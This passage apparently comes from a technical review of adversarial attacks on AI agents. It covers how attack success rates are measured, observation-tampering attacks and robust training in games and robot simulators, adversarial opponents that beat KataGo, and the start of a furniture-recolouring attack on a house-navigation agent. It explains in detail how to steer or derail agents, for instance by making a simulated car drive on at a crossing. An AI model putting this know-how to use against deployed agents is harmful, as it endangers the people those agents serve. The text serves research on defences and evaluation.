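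*AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) adds haze-like noise to a navigation agent's camera images and counts the instructions that the agent completes on clean images but fails under attack. The reported rates must be shares of the clean successes, because the rate for one building is 100% even though the agent's average error there on clean images was 4.5 m, so it must have failed some instructions before the attack. Noise can also turn a failure into a success, so the totals alone don't determine this rate for the 100 deliveries, where successes fell from 80 to 50. If the attack never helps, 30 of the original 80 successes were lost, and the rate is 37.5%. If all 20 deliveries that failed before now succeed, 50 of the original 80 must have failed, and the rate is 62.5%.

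Of the 50 failures under attack, 30 ended somewhere other than the loading bay, so the loss of task success does not measure how much control the attacker had. The best evidence of control in this example is the 16-point gain, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 25 points, based on 100 separate deliveries in each condition.

### Choices that move the rate

The unattacked baseline has to match the attacked runs in everything but the attack. Yang and colleagues needed computer-rendered images to alter objects in their test houses, and switching from photographs to unaltered renderings already reduced the agent's success from 75.6% to 69.6%. Comparing attacked renderings with clean photographs would have counted those 6 points as an effect of the attack, so they used renderings for both. The agent's ability also affects the result. *AgentDojo* found that more capable models tended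 to be easier to attack, possibly because weak models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. *Will the User Ever Know?* therefore compares each model's task success under attack with the same model's success without one.

Random changes serve as a second baseline, which helps separate the effect of an attack's design from the effect of disturbance alone. In Li and Jiang's tests on one agent, their method caused failures on 49.7% of the instructions the agent otherwise completed, compared with 19.1% for Gaussian noise with tuned settings.

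The number of attempts can affect the measured success rate as much as the attack method does. Li and Jiang search for a separate noise pattern for each instruction, with up to 20 rounds of 10 candidates. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways of getting forbidden answers out of a language model. The 89% came from the best of 392 answers and the 31% from a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. Similarly, if a robot has a 20% chance of failing a delivery on each run for reasons unrelated to the attack, an attacker who tries ten useless attacks on each delivery and counts a single failure as success will report success on 89% of deliveries.

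Many researchers count only episodes that the agent completes without the attack. This avoids attributing to the attack failures that would have happened anyway, but it sets the unattacked failure rate to zero by definition, which is misleading if the agent behaves partly at random. If each delivery succeeds with a probability of 80%, about 16 of every 80 deliveries that succeeded once will fail when the robot tries again without an attack. Puthumanaillam and colleagues limit this problem in simulation by fixing the random seed. They also require that the robot can do the attacker's task when told to directly, which makes sense for testing whether an attack can redirect a capable robot. However, the success rate on these filtered cases is higher than the rate over all cases. For one model, OpenVLA, the attack succeeded in 91.8% of the filtered cases, which corresponds to at most about 64%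 of all the cases they selected if the excluded ones count as failures.

Attacks also tend to do best on the cases the attacker used to build them. In the simulated houses of Yang and colleagues, 30% of robots reached the attacker's destination on those cases and 22% did on new ones. Puthumanaillam and colleagues search for an altered instruction and score it in the same task with the same starting position, so their rate measures how often a working alteration exists for a known situation, not how often one alteration would work in situations the attacker has not seen.

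An altered chair has no effect on a robot that never passes it. Yang and colleagues lead the agent to the altered object and start counting there. They also exclude episodes from the stop test if the correct route ends at that spot. This tests the object's effect fairly but doesn't show how often it would matter in a building. Suppose the 20% and 4% in the delivery example applied only to robots that had reached the chair, and a quarter of all deliveries went past it. If the other robots also ended up at the loading bay 4% of the time, the overall rate would be 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%, and the attacker's gain would shrink from 16 percentage points to 4.

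### Checklist for a reported rate

- Find out whether "success" means a changed output, a failed task or the attacker's chosen outcome, and whether partial success counts.
- Look for the same rate without an attack, under otherwise identical conditions, and with random changes of similar size.
- Check which episodes are in the denominator, and why the researchers left others out.
- Check how many attempts the attacker had per episode.
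- See whether the test cases are new or the ones used to build the attack.
- If counting starts when the agent meets the attack, ask how often it would meet it in normal use.
- For a forced stop, look for the distance to the goal and the margin that still counts as success.
- With only 100 episodes, allow for an error of about ten points either way.

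## Experiments in video games and simulated control

Researchers first attacked whole episodes in video games and physics simulators, where an agent can play thousands of times without risk. Most experiments measure lost reward, and only a few measure how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. In most experiments, the attacker knows the agent's weights and can alter every observation.

### Choosing the moment

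Huang and colleagues altered every frame of a game. Lin and colleagues wanted to alter only the frames that count. An episode of L steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose those frames, far too many to try, so their strategically timed attack uses a shortcut. In each state s, the attacker compares the agent's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

The attacker alters the frame only if this preference gap reaches a threshold β, and then tries to make the agent take the action it ranks lowest. For agents that estimate the future reward of each action instead of giving probabilities, the attacker first converts the estimates into probabilities.

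At a junction, the delivery robot might give the kitchen door a probability of 0.90 and the stairwell 0.02, a gap of 0.88. In an open hall, where it can pass a pillar on either side, the gap might be 0.05. With a threshold of β = 0.5, the attacker would act only at the junction. In a Pong episode that Lin and colleagues plot, the gap is above the threshold at step 84, where an altered frame makes the agent miss the ball. At step 25 the gap is below the threshold, and altering the frame does the agent no harm.

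Lin and colleagues attacked agents trained by two methods, DQN and A3C, on five Atari games, changing each pixel value by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, altering a quarter of the frames lowered the score as much as altering all of them. DQN agents were easier to attack in most of the games, and since A3C usually plays better, they suggest that stronger agents may be more robust. A comparison of two training methods is weak evidence for that, and *AgentDojo* later found the opposite tendency among language-model agents.

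A large gap shows that the agent strongly prefers one action, but not that a mistake would do much harm. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested the timed attack in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The attack tended to strike on straight stretches, where the agent earns the most reward and so has strong preferences, but where a steering error does little harm. It had to attack about 80 of an episode's 400 steps to do as much damage as attacking one well-chosen step.

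### Predicting the damage

In the critical point attack, which Sun and colleagues designed to find that one step, the attacker estimates the damage before acting. The attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At step t, the model predicts where the agent will be M steps later if nobody interferes, and where it will be if the attacker forces each possible sequence of N actions. The attacker compares the two predictions with a danger score T, written by hand for the task:

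damage = |T(predicted state with attack) − T(predicted state without attack)|

If the damage exceeds a threshold for some sequence, the attacker forces that sequence. Otherwise the attacker waits a step and repeats the calculation.

In the racing simulator, T is the car's distance from the middle of the road. The attacker tries 200 steering angles and looks three steps ahead. In one example, no angle would do enough harm at step 36, but at step 64 one of them would put the car in danger by step 67. A single forced action at such a moment usually made the car crash or lose control. The attack identified the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. In Pong and Breakout, two forced actions were enough to make the agent miss the ball.

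The antagonist attack, from the same paper, uses a second policy instead of a hand-written danger score. At each step, this policy decides whether to attack and which action to force, up to a fixed number of attacks per episode. It learns by trial and error, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The attack needed three steps in Pong and Breakout. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control, it needed one step against a hopping robot, two against a balancing pole, three against a two-legged walker and five against a running robot, although the figure in the paper's abstract is "fewer than 5".

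The paper compares the one or two steps its attack needs with the 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported, which exaggerates the improvement in the video games. When Sun and colleagues reran the timed attack, it needed only six steps in Pong and five in Breakout. The six steps in Pong were 9% of the total, so the total was about 67 steps, far fewer than in a full game. The counts therefore seem to cover one rally or one life.

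In the racing simulator, the improvement from 80 steps to one is real, and it probably depends on whether the agent can recover. A car has time to correct a steering error on a straight, but not in a corner. A crash leaves no later steps in which to earn reward, though it isn't strictly a forced early stop, because the agent doesn't choose to end the task.

### Luring an agent to a chosen screen

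The timed, critical point and antagonist attacks all aim to lower the score. Lin and colleagues also built an attack for trajectory steering, the enchanting attack, which tries to bring the agent to a chosen target state H steps later. It works as follows:

1. A video prediction model, trained on recordings of the game, predicts the screen that any sequence of H actions would lead to.
2. The attacker draws 2,000 random action sequences and ranks them by how close the predicted final screen is to the target screen.
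3. The attacker keeps the best 400, makes the actions in them more likely, and draws again. After several rounds, the best sequence becomes the plan.
4. The attacker alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the plan.
5. The game produces a new frame, and the attacker makes a new plan from there, in case the last step failed.

To avoid choosing easy targets by hand, Lin and colleagues saved the game, took H random actions, and used the resulting screen as the target. They restored the saved game and launched the attack. An attempt counted as a success if the pixel distance between the final screen and the target was below a set threshold. When H was under 40, more than 70% of attempts succeeded in three of the five games. The rate was lower in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

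These are attacker-goal success rates, but the paper gives no baseline rate for reaching the same targets without an attack. At H = 1 the target is only one action away from the starting screen, so many attempts would probably succeed anyway. The targets are also arbitrary screens, not harmful ones. Still, success at longer horizons is hard to explain by luck. If 20 forced actions all had to succeed independently, an overall rate of 70% would require each one to succeed about 98% of the time. Planning again after each step lowers that requirement, since the attacker can work around a failure.

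Sun and colleagues argue that the enchanting attack often fails because future states and actions are hard to predict and enforce, especially over a long time. The results in Seaquest and ChopperCommand support their point about prediction. Enforcement seems to be the smaller problem, since Sun and colleagues say that the method both groups use to force single actions succeeds 100% of the time. They did not rerun the enchanting attack. Their own critical point attack avoids long-range prediction by looking only two or three steps ahead, which is enough to cause a crash but usually not to lead an agent somewhere distant.

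### Giving the agent another goal

An attacker may care more about a lasting pattern of behaviour than a single end state. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) gave Pong agents a new goal, to hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not this won the point. They placed a second neural network g in front of the agent's network Q to add a small change to the screen x, so the agent acts on Q(x + g(x)). They trained the combined network on the new goal as if it were a single agent, but kept Q fixed so that only g could learn. After training, g can produce these changes without gradients or separate planning.

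Eight agents, three of them published by OpenAI, each played 40,000 frames from five different starting seeds. Without the attack, they hit the middle section about 100 times as a by-product of trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents that Tretschk and colleagues had trained from scratch to do so. The changes to the screen were visible but not large enough to hinder a human player. The attacker needs full access to the agent's network while training the attack and control of the agent's input afterwards, and must retrain the attack whenever the agent changes.

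Tretschk and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, which shows how the per-decision success rate affects steering. A network trained for the new goal chose an action in each frame, and the fast gradient sign method tried to make the agent take it. This worked in 86% to 95% of frames against the five agents they had trained themselves, and those agents pursued the new goal about as well as under the main attack. It worked in only 49% to 61% of frames against the three OpenAI agents, which hit the middle section much less often. The main attack steered all eight agents, probably because g had learned which changes work on each agent over a whole game.

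Tretschk and colleagues could write their goal as a simple rule. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) aims to let attackers specify behaviour that is hard to put into a formula. In its example, an attacker who only lowers a coin-collecting robot's reward will keep it away from the coins, but won't make it walk into a bomb.

RAT learns the wanted behaviour from comparisons. A judge sees two short clips of behaviour and says which is closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model gives each clip a total score, r₁ or r₂, and the training fits these scores to the judge's choices through

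P(the judge prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A lead of 2 points, for instance, corresponds to a probability of 88%. An "intention policy" then learns to score highly under this reward model. Finally, an attack network learns to alter the victim's observations so that the victim's action probabilities match those of the intention policy. A weighting function emphasizes the states that matter most for the attack.

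Bai and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms with two sets of eight tasks. In the first set, the arm had to move an object to within 5 cm of a place the attacker had chosen. In the second, it had to do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window that it had learned to open. They compared RAT with two other attacks that learn by trial and error. SA-RL, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses the altered observation directly. PA-AD chooses a target action and then computes a change to the observation that should trigger it. Both were designed to lower the victim's reward, so Bai and colleagues instead trained them with a reward for achieving the attacker's goal, either exact or learned from comparisons. The table averages the results over the eight tasks in each set.

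| Attack | Object moved to the attacker's place | Opposite task done |
|---|---|---|
| RAT | 85% | 91% |
| SA-RL, exact reward | 63% | 24% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 13% | 14% |
| PA-AD, exact reward | 1% | 23% |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 1% | 26% |
| Random changes | 0% | 1% |

These results are the clearest evidence for steering among these experiments because they measure how often the attacker's goal was achieved and include a suitable baseline. An arm that closes a window it should open also fails its user's task. Results vary a good deal between tasks, and SA-RL with the exact reward beat RAT in two of the 16. RAT's success seems to depend on the intention policy. Without it, the success rate in one drawer task fell from 99% to 22%, whereas removing the weighting of important moments lowered it only to 91%.

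In these experiments, a program that always gave the correct answer made between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task, although Bai and colleagues describe the goals as human preferences. Real people would make mistakes and tire. The paper also shows attacks on Decision Transformers, which learn from recorded behaviour. Under attack, one simulated runner ran backwards and a walker balanced on one foot.

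### Why the defence used for classifiers failed

Several groups adapted adversarial training from image classifiers to agents by altering observations during training, with poor results. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21, one early attempt raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, according to a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method systematically and found that it damaged the agents more than an attacker would have. With no attack during the test, an ordinary agent controlling the hopping robot scored 3,168, one attacked in half of its training steps scored 174, and one attacked in every training step scored 6.

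An image classifier trained on attacked pictures still has the correct labels to learn from, however strong the attack, but an agent has no labels and must learn from what happens when it acts. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that altered observations compound along a trajectory. If the attack is too strong, the task becomes practically unsolvable and the agent has nothing to learn from. For example, a robot that falls over in every training episode can't learn to walk. If the attack is too weak, the agent doesn't become robust. The paper therefore proposes regulating the attack's strength during training.

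Training an agent against known attackers gives it little protection against new ones, according to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024). The early attackers were often weak, so an agent could do well against them and still fail against a stronger one.

### The smoothness penalty

Zhang and colleagues took another route, which follows from their bound on lost return. To make the agent's action probabilities less sensitive to altered observations, they add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

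total loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

For each state s that the agent visits, the penalty is the largest change in the agent's behaviour, measured by D, that a permitted false observation ŝ can cause. The weight κ sets how much the penalty counts. In robot control, the agent usually draws its action from a bell curve around a mean, and D is half the square of the mean's shift, measured in standard deviations. If the false observation moves the mean by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the penalty is ½ · (0.2/0.5)² = 0.08. In video games, where actions are discrete, the penalty applies if a false observation can bring another action close to overtaking the best one.

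Finding the worst ŝ is the hard part because the change and its gradient are both zero at ŝ = s, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper limit on how far the network's output can move over all of B(s). They can also use this limit to prove that no permitted alteration would change a given action.

Under the strongest of five attacks, a simulated humanoid scored 6,074 when trained with the penalty, compared with 884 under ordinary training. The hopping robot's score rose from 734 to 1,403. The penalty also improved the humanoid's score without an attack, from 5,271 to 6,624. In Pong, the score under attack rose from −21 to +21, and the method proved that no permitted alteration could have changed any of the agent's actions in the test episodes.

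That proof covers changes of up to 1/255, or one brightness step, while tests of image classifiers commonly allow 8/255. In RoadRunner, a more complicated game, only 47.5% of actions had such a guarantee. A single unprotected action may change the rest of the game, so guaranteeing most actions does not guarantee the score. Researchers are still looking for a way to guarantee the score, for instance in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

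### Attackers that learn, and agents that learn with them

A year later, Zhang and colleagues showed that these tests had been too easy. Their learned attacker, SA-RL, did more damage than the earlier attacks, even without access to the agent's weights. On a four-legged robot with ordinary training, the best earlier attack had reduced the score from 5,687 to 268, at which the robot hardly moved. SA-RL reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way. It produced this behaviour because it gave the lowest reward, not because anyone had specified a direction, so reducing the reward and controlling the agent happened to coincide.

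Agents trained with the smoothness penalty also scored lower than under earlier attacks. The four-legged robot scored 2,511, compared with 3,412 under the best of those attacks. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input but doesn't train the agent to plan for false observations.

To do that, Zhang and colleagues trained the agent and attacker in turn, a method called ATLA. The agent trains against the current attacker, the attacker adapts to the improved agent, and the cycle repeats. They also gave the agent a memory, since a sequence of observations can reveal tampering that is not detectable in a single one. The table shows the score without an attack, followed by the lowest score under six kinds of attack. The last column combines alternating training, memory and the smoothness penalty.

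| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Four-legged robot | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| Runner | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

When there was no attack, the penalty alone halved the runner's score, while the combined method kept most of the original score. The combined method also held up better under attack in all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each method and report the one with median robustness, which matters because results in reinforcement learning vary widely from one training run to the next.

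Bai and colleagues later trained agents against RAT. In most of the robot-arm tasks they report, these agents had higher average scores under attack than agents trained with older methods. However, they report only the reward the agents earned, which does not show how often RAT could still make the agents behave as the attacker wanted.

### Where robust training stands

According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), today's methods still fall into the two families that these papers started. One adds a penalty to the training objective, and the other trains the agent on attacked episodes. Penalties usually need less data because they don't require training an attacker.

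Belaire and colleagues argue that the penalties make an attack less likely to change the agent's action, but don't reduce the harm when it does. In a motorway simulator, an agent hardened with RADIAL, a penalty-based method, scored 28.6 without an attack and 2.4 under one. An ordinary agent scored 24.8 and 13.6, although its results under attack varied enormously. The other common approach, which maximises the worst-case score, tends to make agents too cautious when there is no attack.

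In their own method, the agent reasons about what an attacker would do. It considers all the true states that could be behind its observation, and gives more weight to those from which this false observation would have changed its behaviour most effectively. If an attacker in state A could have used a much more effective false observation, state A is an unlikely explanation. Training then rewards a high ordinary score and penalises actions that would turn out badly in the likely true states.

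Against PA-AD, the agents trained this way kept between 57% and 92% of their unattacked score in four MuJoCo tasks, while ordinary agents kept at most 9%. Belaire and colleagues trained each attacker for 500 episodes, and longer training might produce stronger attackers. They also report that their agents withstood the timed and critical point attacks. A rival method, Protected, scored higher against PA-AD in three of the four tasks, but it adapts over as many as 800 complete runs against the attacker, which is impractical for a self-driving car because failed runs could mean crashes.

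Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain why combinations of penalties tend to work better than single ones. They derive a limit on lost return for each of three common methods and find the smoothness term of Zhang and colleagues in all three limits. They also correct the constant in the 2020 bound. The weight of the penalty matters a great deal, and designers usually choose it by trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead set a minimum for the agent's worst-case return. During training, the weight rises while that return is below the minimum and falls once it is above.

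These defences are still hard to compare because papers use different attacks, limits on the changes and victims. *RoAd-RL* (2026) offers a shared library and benchmark, which may help.

A more basic objection is that nearly all of these defences assume each number in the observation changes only slightly. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences for agents that take images as input looked strong because such changes hardly ever alter what an image shows. In a driving simulator, a conventional attack that can change each pixel value by up to 15/255 covers the picture with visible noise, but the pedestrians on the crossing are still in it.

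The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce a new, believable picture at each step. It steers the model towards pictures that lead the agent to a harmful action and are consistent with what the agent has already seen. Two versions of the attack make the agent's car drive on when it should brake. One removes the pedestrians from the scene and changes nothing else. The other shows the agent an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing, much like the perfect illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues, which did not scale to images.

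SHIFT reduced the reward by more than 50% in several environments and broke every defence tested, including some that use diffusion models to clean up altered images. However, the attacker must know the true state at every moment, the agent's policy and its defences. Making the policy smoother would not solve the problem. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to behave differently when the crossing is empty, so a policy that reacts the same way to both images would be useless even without an attacker.

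## Matches against Go programs that were led to pass too early

The attackers in video games and simulators altered what the agent observed. An opponent in a board game can't do that, because both players see the same board, but it can choose moves that lead the other player into a mistake. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first attack used only legal moves to make KataGo pass too early.

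### How a game of Go ends

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. A pass therefore works like STOP if the opponent passes too.

Wang and colleagues scored the games by a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go. Players get one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in areas that touch only their own stones. A stone that cannot avoid capture still counts until someone captures it. If White has walled off 100 connected empty intersections but one doomed black stone stands among them, White gets no points for them. The version used in these matches removes such stones automatically, but only where White's surrounding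 stones would survive even if White never moved again.

The trained opponent secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the areas that KataGo dominates. KataGo appears to be far ahead and passes before capturing those stones. The opponent then passes too, which ends the game. KataGo's much larger areas don't count because they still contain the opponent's stones, so the opponent wins with its corner.

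### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it learned to do both by playing against itself. The opponent learned from games against a copy of KataGo whose weights never changed. Wang and colleagues trained the opponent only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They did not use KataGo's weights but could query its network on any position, and the opponent used these queries to predict KataGo's replies when searching for a move.

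The opponent started with random weights and would have lost every game against the latest KataGo, so it first played an older version and moved to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games.

The attacking program won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%, against the latest KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, or 0.13% of the estimated computing time used to train KataGo. Yet a Go novice among the researchers beat the attacking program by a wide margin.

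In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so the opponent's win rate is both the attacker-goal success rate and KataGo's failure rate. To find out whether the passes caused the losses, Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

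The opponent's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were very different from any in KataGo's games against itself.

### Why looking ahead prevents the bad pass

KataGo normally runs a tree search, which tries out possible continuations before each move. Each step of this search is called a visit, and KataGo's play becomes superhuman at around 100 visits per move. Without search, KataGo chooses moves directly from its network's evaluation of the current position.

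The search rates a move by the average value of the positions it has examined after that move. Each value comes from the network unless the game is over, in which case it comes from the actual score. Suppose the network rates the position after KataGo's pass at 0.995, where 1 is a certain win. If the search then tries a pass by the opponent, the game ends in a loss for KataGo, with a value of 0. The average falls to about 0.50, and a second visit to the same ending lowers it to 0.33. Ordinary moves still rate close to 0.995, so the search favors them over the pass after looking only two moves ahead.

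At 8 visits, the opponent won 15.3% of games when it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and 87.8% when it reran KataGo's search for every predicted reply, which takes far more computing. At 16 visits even this more accurate method won only 8%, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

The study's first version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), reported a win rate above 80% against a near-superhuman KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches and got the lower figures. The pass attack therefore beats a strong network without search, but not a superhuman program.

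### The objection to the scoring rule

After two passes, human players instead agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. If they disagree, they play on or call a referee. By this custom, KataGo would have won the games it lost to the pass attack, so the attack arguably exploits a technicality. *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, a thread on a Go server's forum, describes KataGo's trouble with such passes as more of a mismatch than a bug.

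Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and this rule set was at least as common in its training as any other. They had also turned off KataGo's option to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. A commenter in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper's first version, adds that the rules KataGo trained on are closer to human rules than the original Tromp–Taylor rules are, and attributes the losses to the network not always recognising immediately that a pass is dangerous.

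The reply shows that KataGo failed at its assigned task, but not that it misread the board in a way a human player would recognise, since the scattered stones really were doomed. Whether an agent stops too early always depends on how the task is scored, as it did for the robot that stopped just short of the kitchen.

### A patch and its side effect

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own completely secure territory. The opponent lost all 1,600 games against the patched program, which confirms that it had been winning by getting KataGo to pass early. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch was meant to keep later attackers from getting stuck on this trick.

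The patch sometimes kept the program from passing when it should. In a position called seki, neither player can safely move in a shared area, because whoever moves first loses stones there. Passing may then be the right choice. In one such position, KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to move, so it loses its stones and then the game, by 25.5 points. Another trained opponent consistently set up positions like this and beat the patched program, though it lost to the unpatched one.

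The patch and the search both depend on exact rules, which let a program calculate what it would lose by passing. A delivery robot has no such rules for judging from camera images whether it has reached the kitchen.

### Luring KataGo into a ring

When Wang and colleagues trained a new opponent against the patched program, it found a different weakness. They call the result the cyclic attack. One game against KataGo with 1,600 visits went as follows:

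1. From move 20, the opponent built a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead.
2. KataGo surrounded it, and its stones gradually formed a closed ring.
3. From move 74, the opponent slowly surrounded the ring.
4. At move 189, the ring lost its last chance of escape. Until then, even someone who had played for only a few months might have saved it.
5. The loss of the ring decided the game.

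In such games, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, so that the network counts the same liberties several times and overestimates how safe the group is. The scoring objection does not apply to these games, because the opponent captures the stones.

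This attack is closer to steering an agent along a chosen path than to making it stop early, although the opponent was rewarded only for winning and nobody specified the ring as a target. A Go expert on the team studied ten games that the opponent lost and found that KataGo had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them. In four, the opponent could have captured it but played the wrong move. The opponent's win rate therefore understates how often it led KataGo to build the ring.

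Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 search visits, the patched version lost 95.7% of games and the unpatched version lost 97.3%. The unpatched version still lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million, though a single move can take more than an hour with ten million visits. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true loss rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

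Search helps less here because a mistake takes more moves to lead to a capture than a bad pass takes to end the game. Most of the continuations it explores stop at an unfinished position, where it has to rely on the network's mistaken estimate. The expert went back to KataGo's last chance to win in ten games it had lost. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. Five positions from games against a stronger KataGo remained unsolved even with a billion visits. The opponent also learned to set deeper traps as it trained against deeper search, and the average number of moves between the deciding mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4.

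The expert learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. The trained opponent played more than 2,300 public games there and ranked at about beginner level.

### Training against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original cyclic attack won none of 400 games against a new version with moderate search. Wang and colleagues then kept training their attacking program against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in a different part of the board.

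*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of those two alternated between training the attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the local processing had caused the weakness, the transformer should have removed it.

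| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, next attacker in the series | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% |
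| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

The attackers of the convolutional networks needed between 5% and 26% as much computing as went into the programs they beat. Most of their attacks were variations on the ring, and a human amateur can answer these variations in the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring first. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, but that the defence does not carry over to new variants.

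The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But the nine rounds also weakened the program in ordinary play, and the hardened version lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from. The attackers also had an advantage in the test because they could practise against a finished program that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might do better if it kept learning while under attack, or if there were faster ways to find attacks to train on.

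The patch stopped the early-pass attack, and training against the patched program did not bring it back. But that training produced another attack, the cyclic attack. Against KataGo without search, the attacker's win rate fell from 99.9% to zero with the patch, then rose to 100% with the cyclic attack. The cyclic attack took about 109 times as much computing as the early-pass attack, although much of that went into beating KataGo with search.

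KataGo's search has since changed as well, through a setting from April 2025 listed in the release notes collected under KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). When a pass would end the game, the setting makes the search examine both passing and continuing to play, if it has enough visits. This addresses the kind of error behind the pass attack, but not the misjudgment of rings of stones.

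In summer 2026 KataGo also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play much better and misread complicated fights less often. Those results are for ordinary games, and there seems to be no published test of the new networks against an opponent trained to beat them. The earlier transformer's failure is a reason to doubt that they would withstand one, but it isn't conclusive, because Tseng and colleagues trained that transformer with far less computing than KataGo's main networks.

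## Simulated house navigation: one altered object that stops or diverts the agent

KataGo's opponent provoked its mistakes by responding to its moves. A robot in a building usually has no opponent, but someone may have tampered with the furniture before it arrived. Yang and colleagues tested how one recoloured object affects an agent that follows written directions through simulated houses. They used the same method to make the agent stop at the object and to steer it along a path they had chosen, so the two attacks can be compared directly.

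### The task and the agent

The agent starts in a scanned house and receives a written route, such as "leave the bedroom, pass the sofa and wait by the kitchen table". At each place it gets 36 images that cover everything around it. The routes come from Room-to-Room (R2R) and from RxR, a larger multilingual collection set in the same houses. RxR routes average eight moves and 78 words of instruction, compared with five moves and 29 words in R2R.

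The agent, HAMT, is a widely used transformer network. It stores earlier observations from the route, so an object can still affect its decisions after leaving view. Yang and colleagues used HAMT's published weights unchanged.

### Recolouring a piece of furniture

They built each attack in four steps:

1. They took a test route and looked for a place on it where a chair, cabinet, table, plant, sofa or television filled at least 40% of one of the 36 images. At least five training routes had to pass through the same place.
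2. They picked a destination at least 3 m from the end of the user's route and took the shortest path to it from the object.
3. A differentiable renderer drew the agent's views from a 3D model of the house. With such a renderer, an attacker can calculate how a change to any colour on the object's surface would change HAMT's action probabilities.
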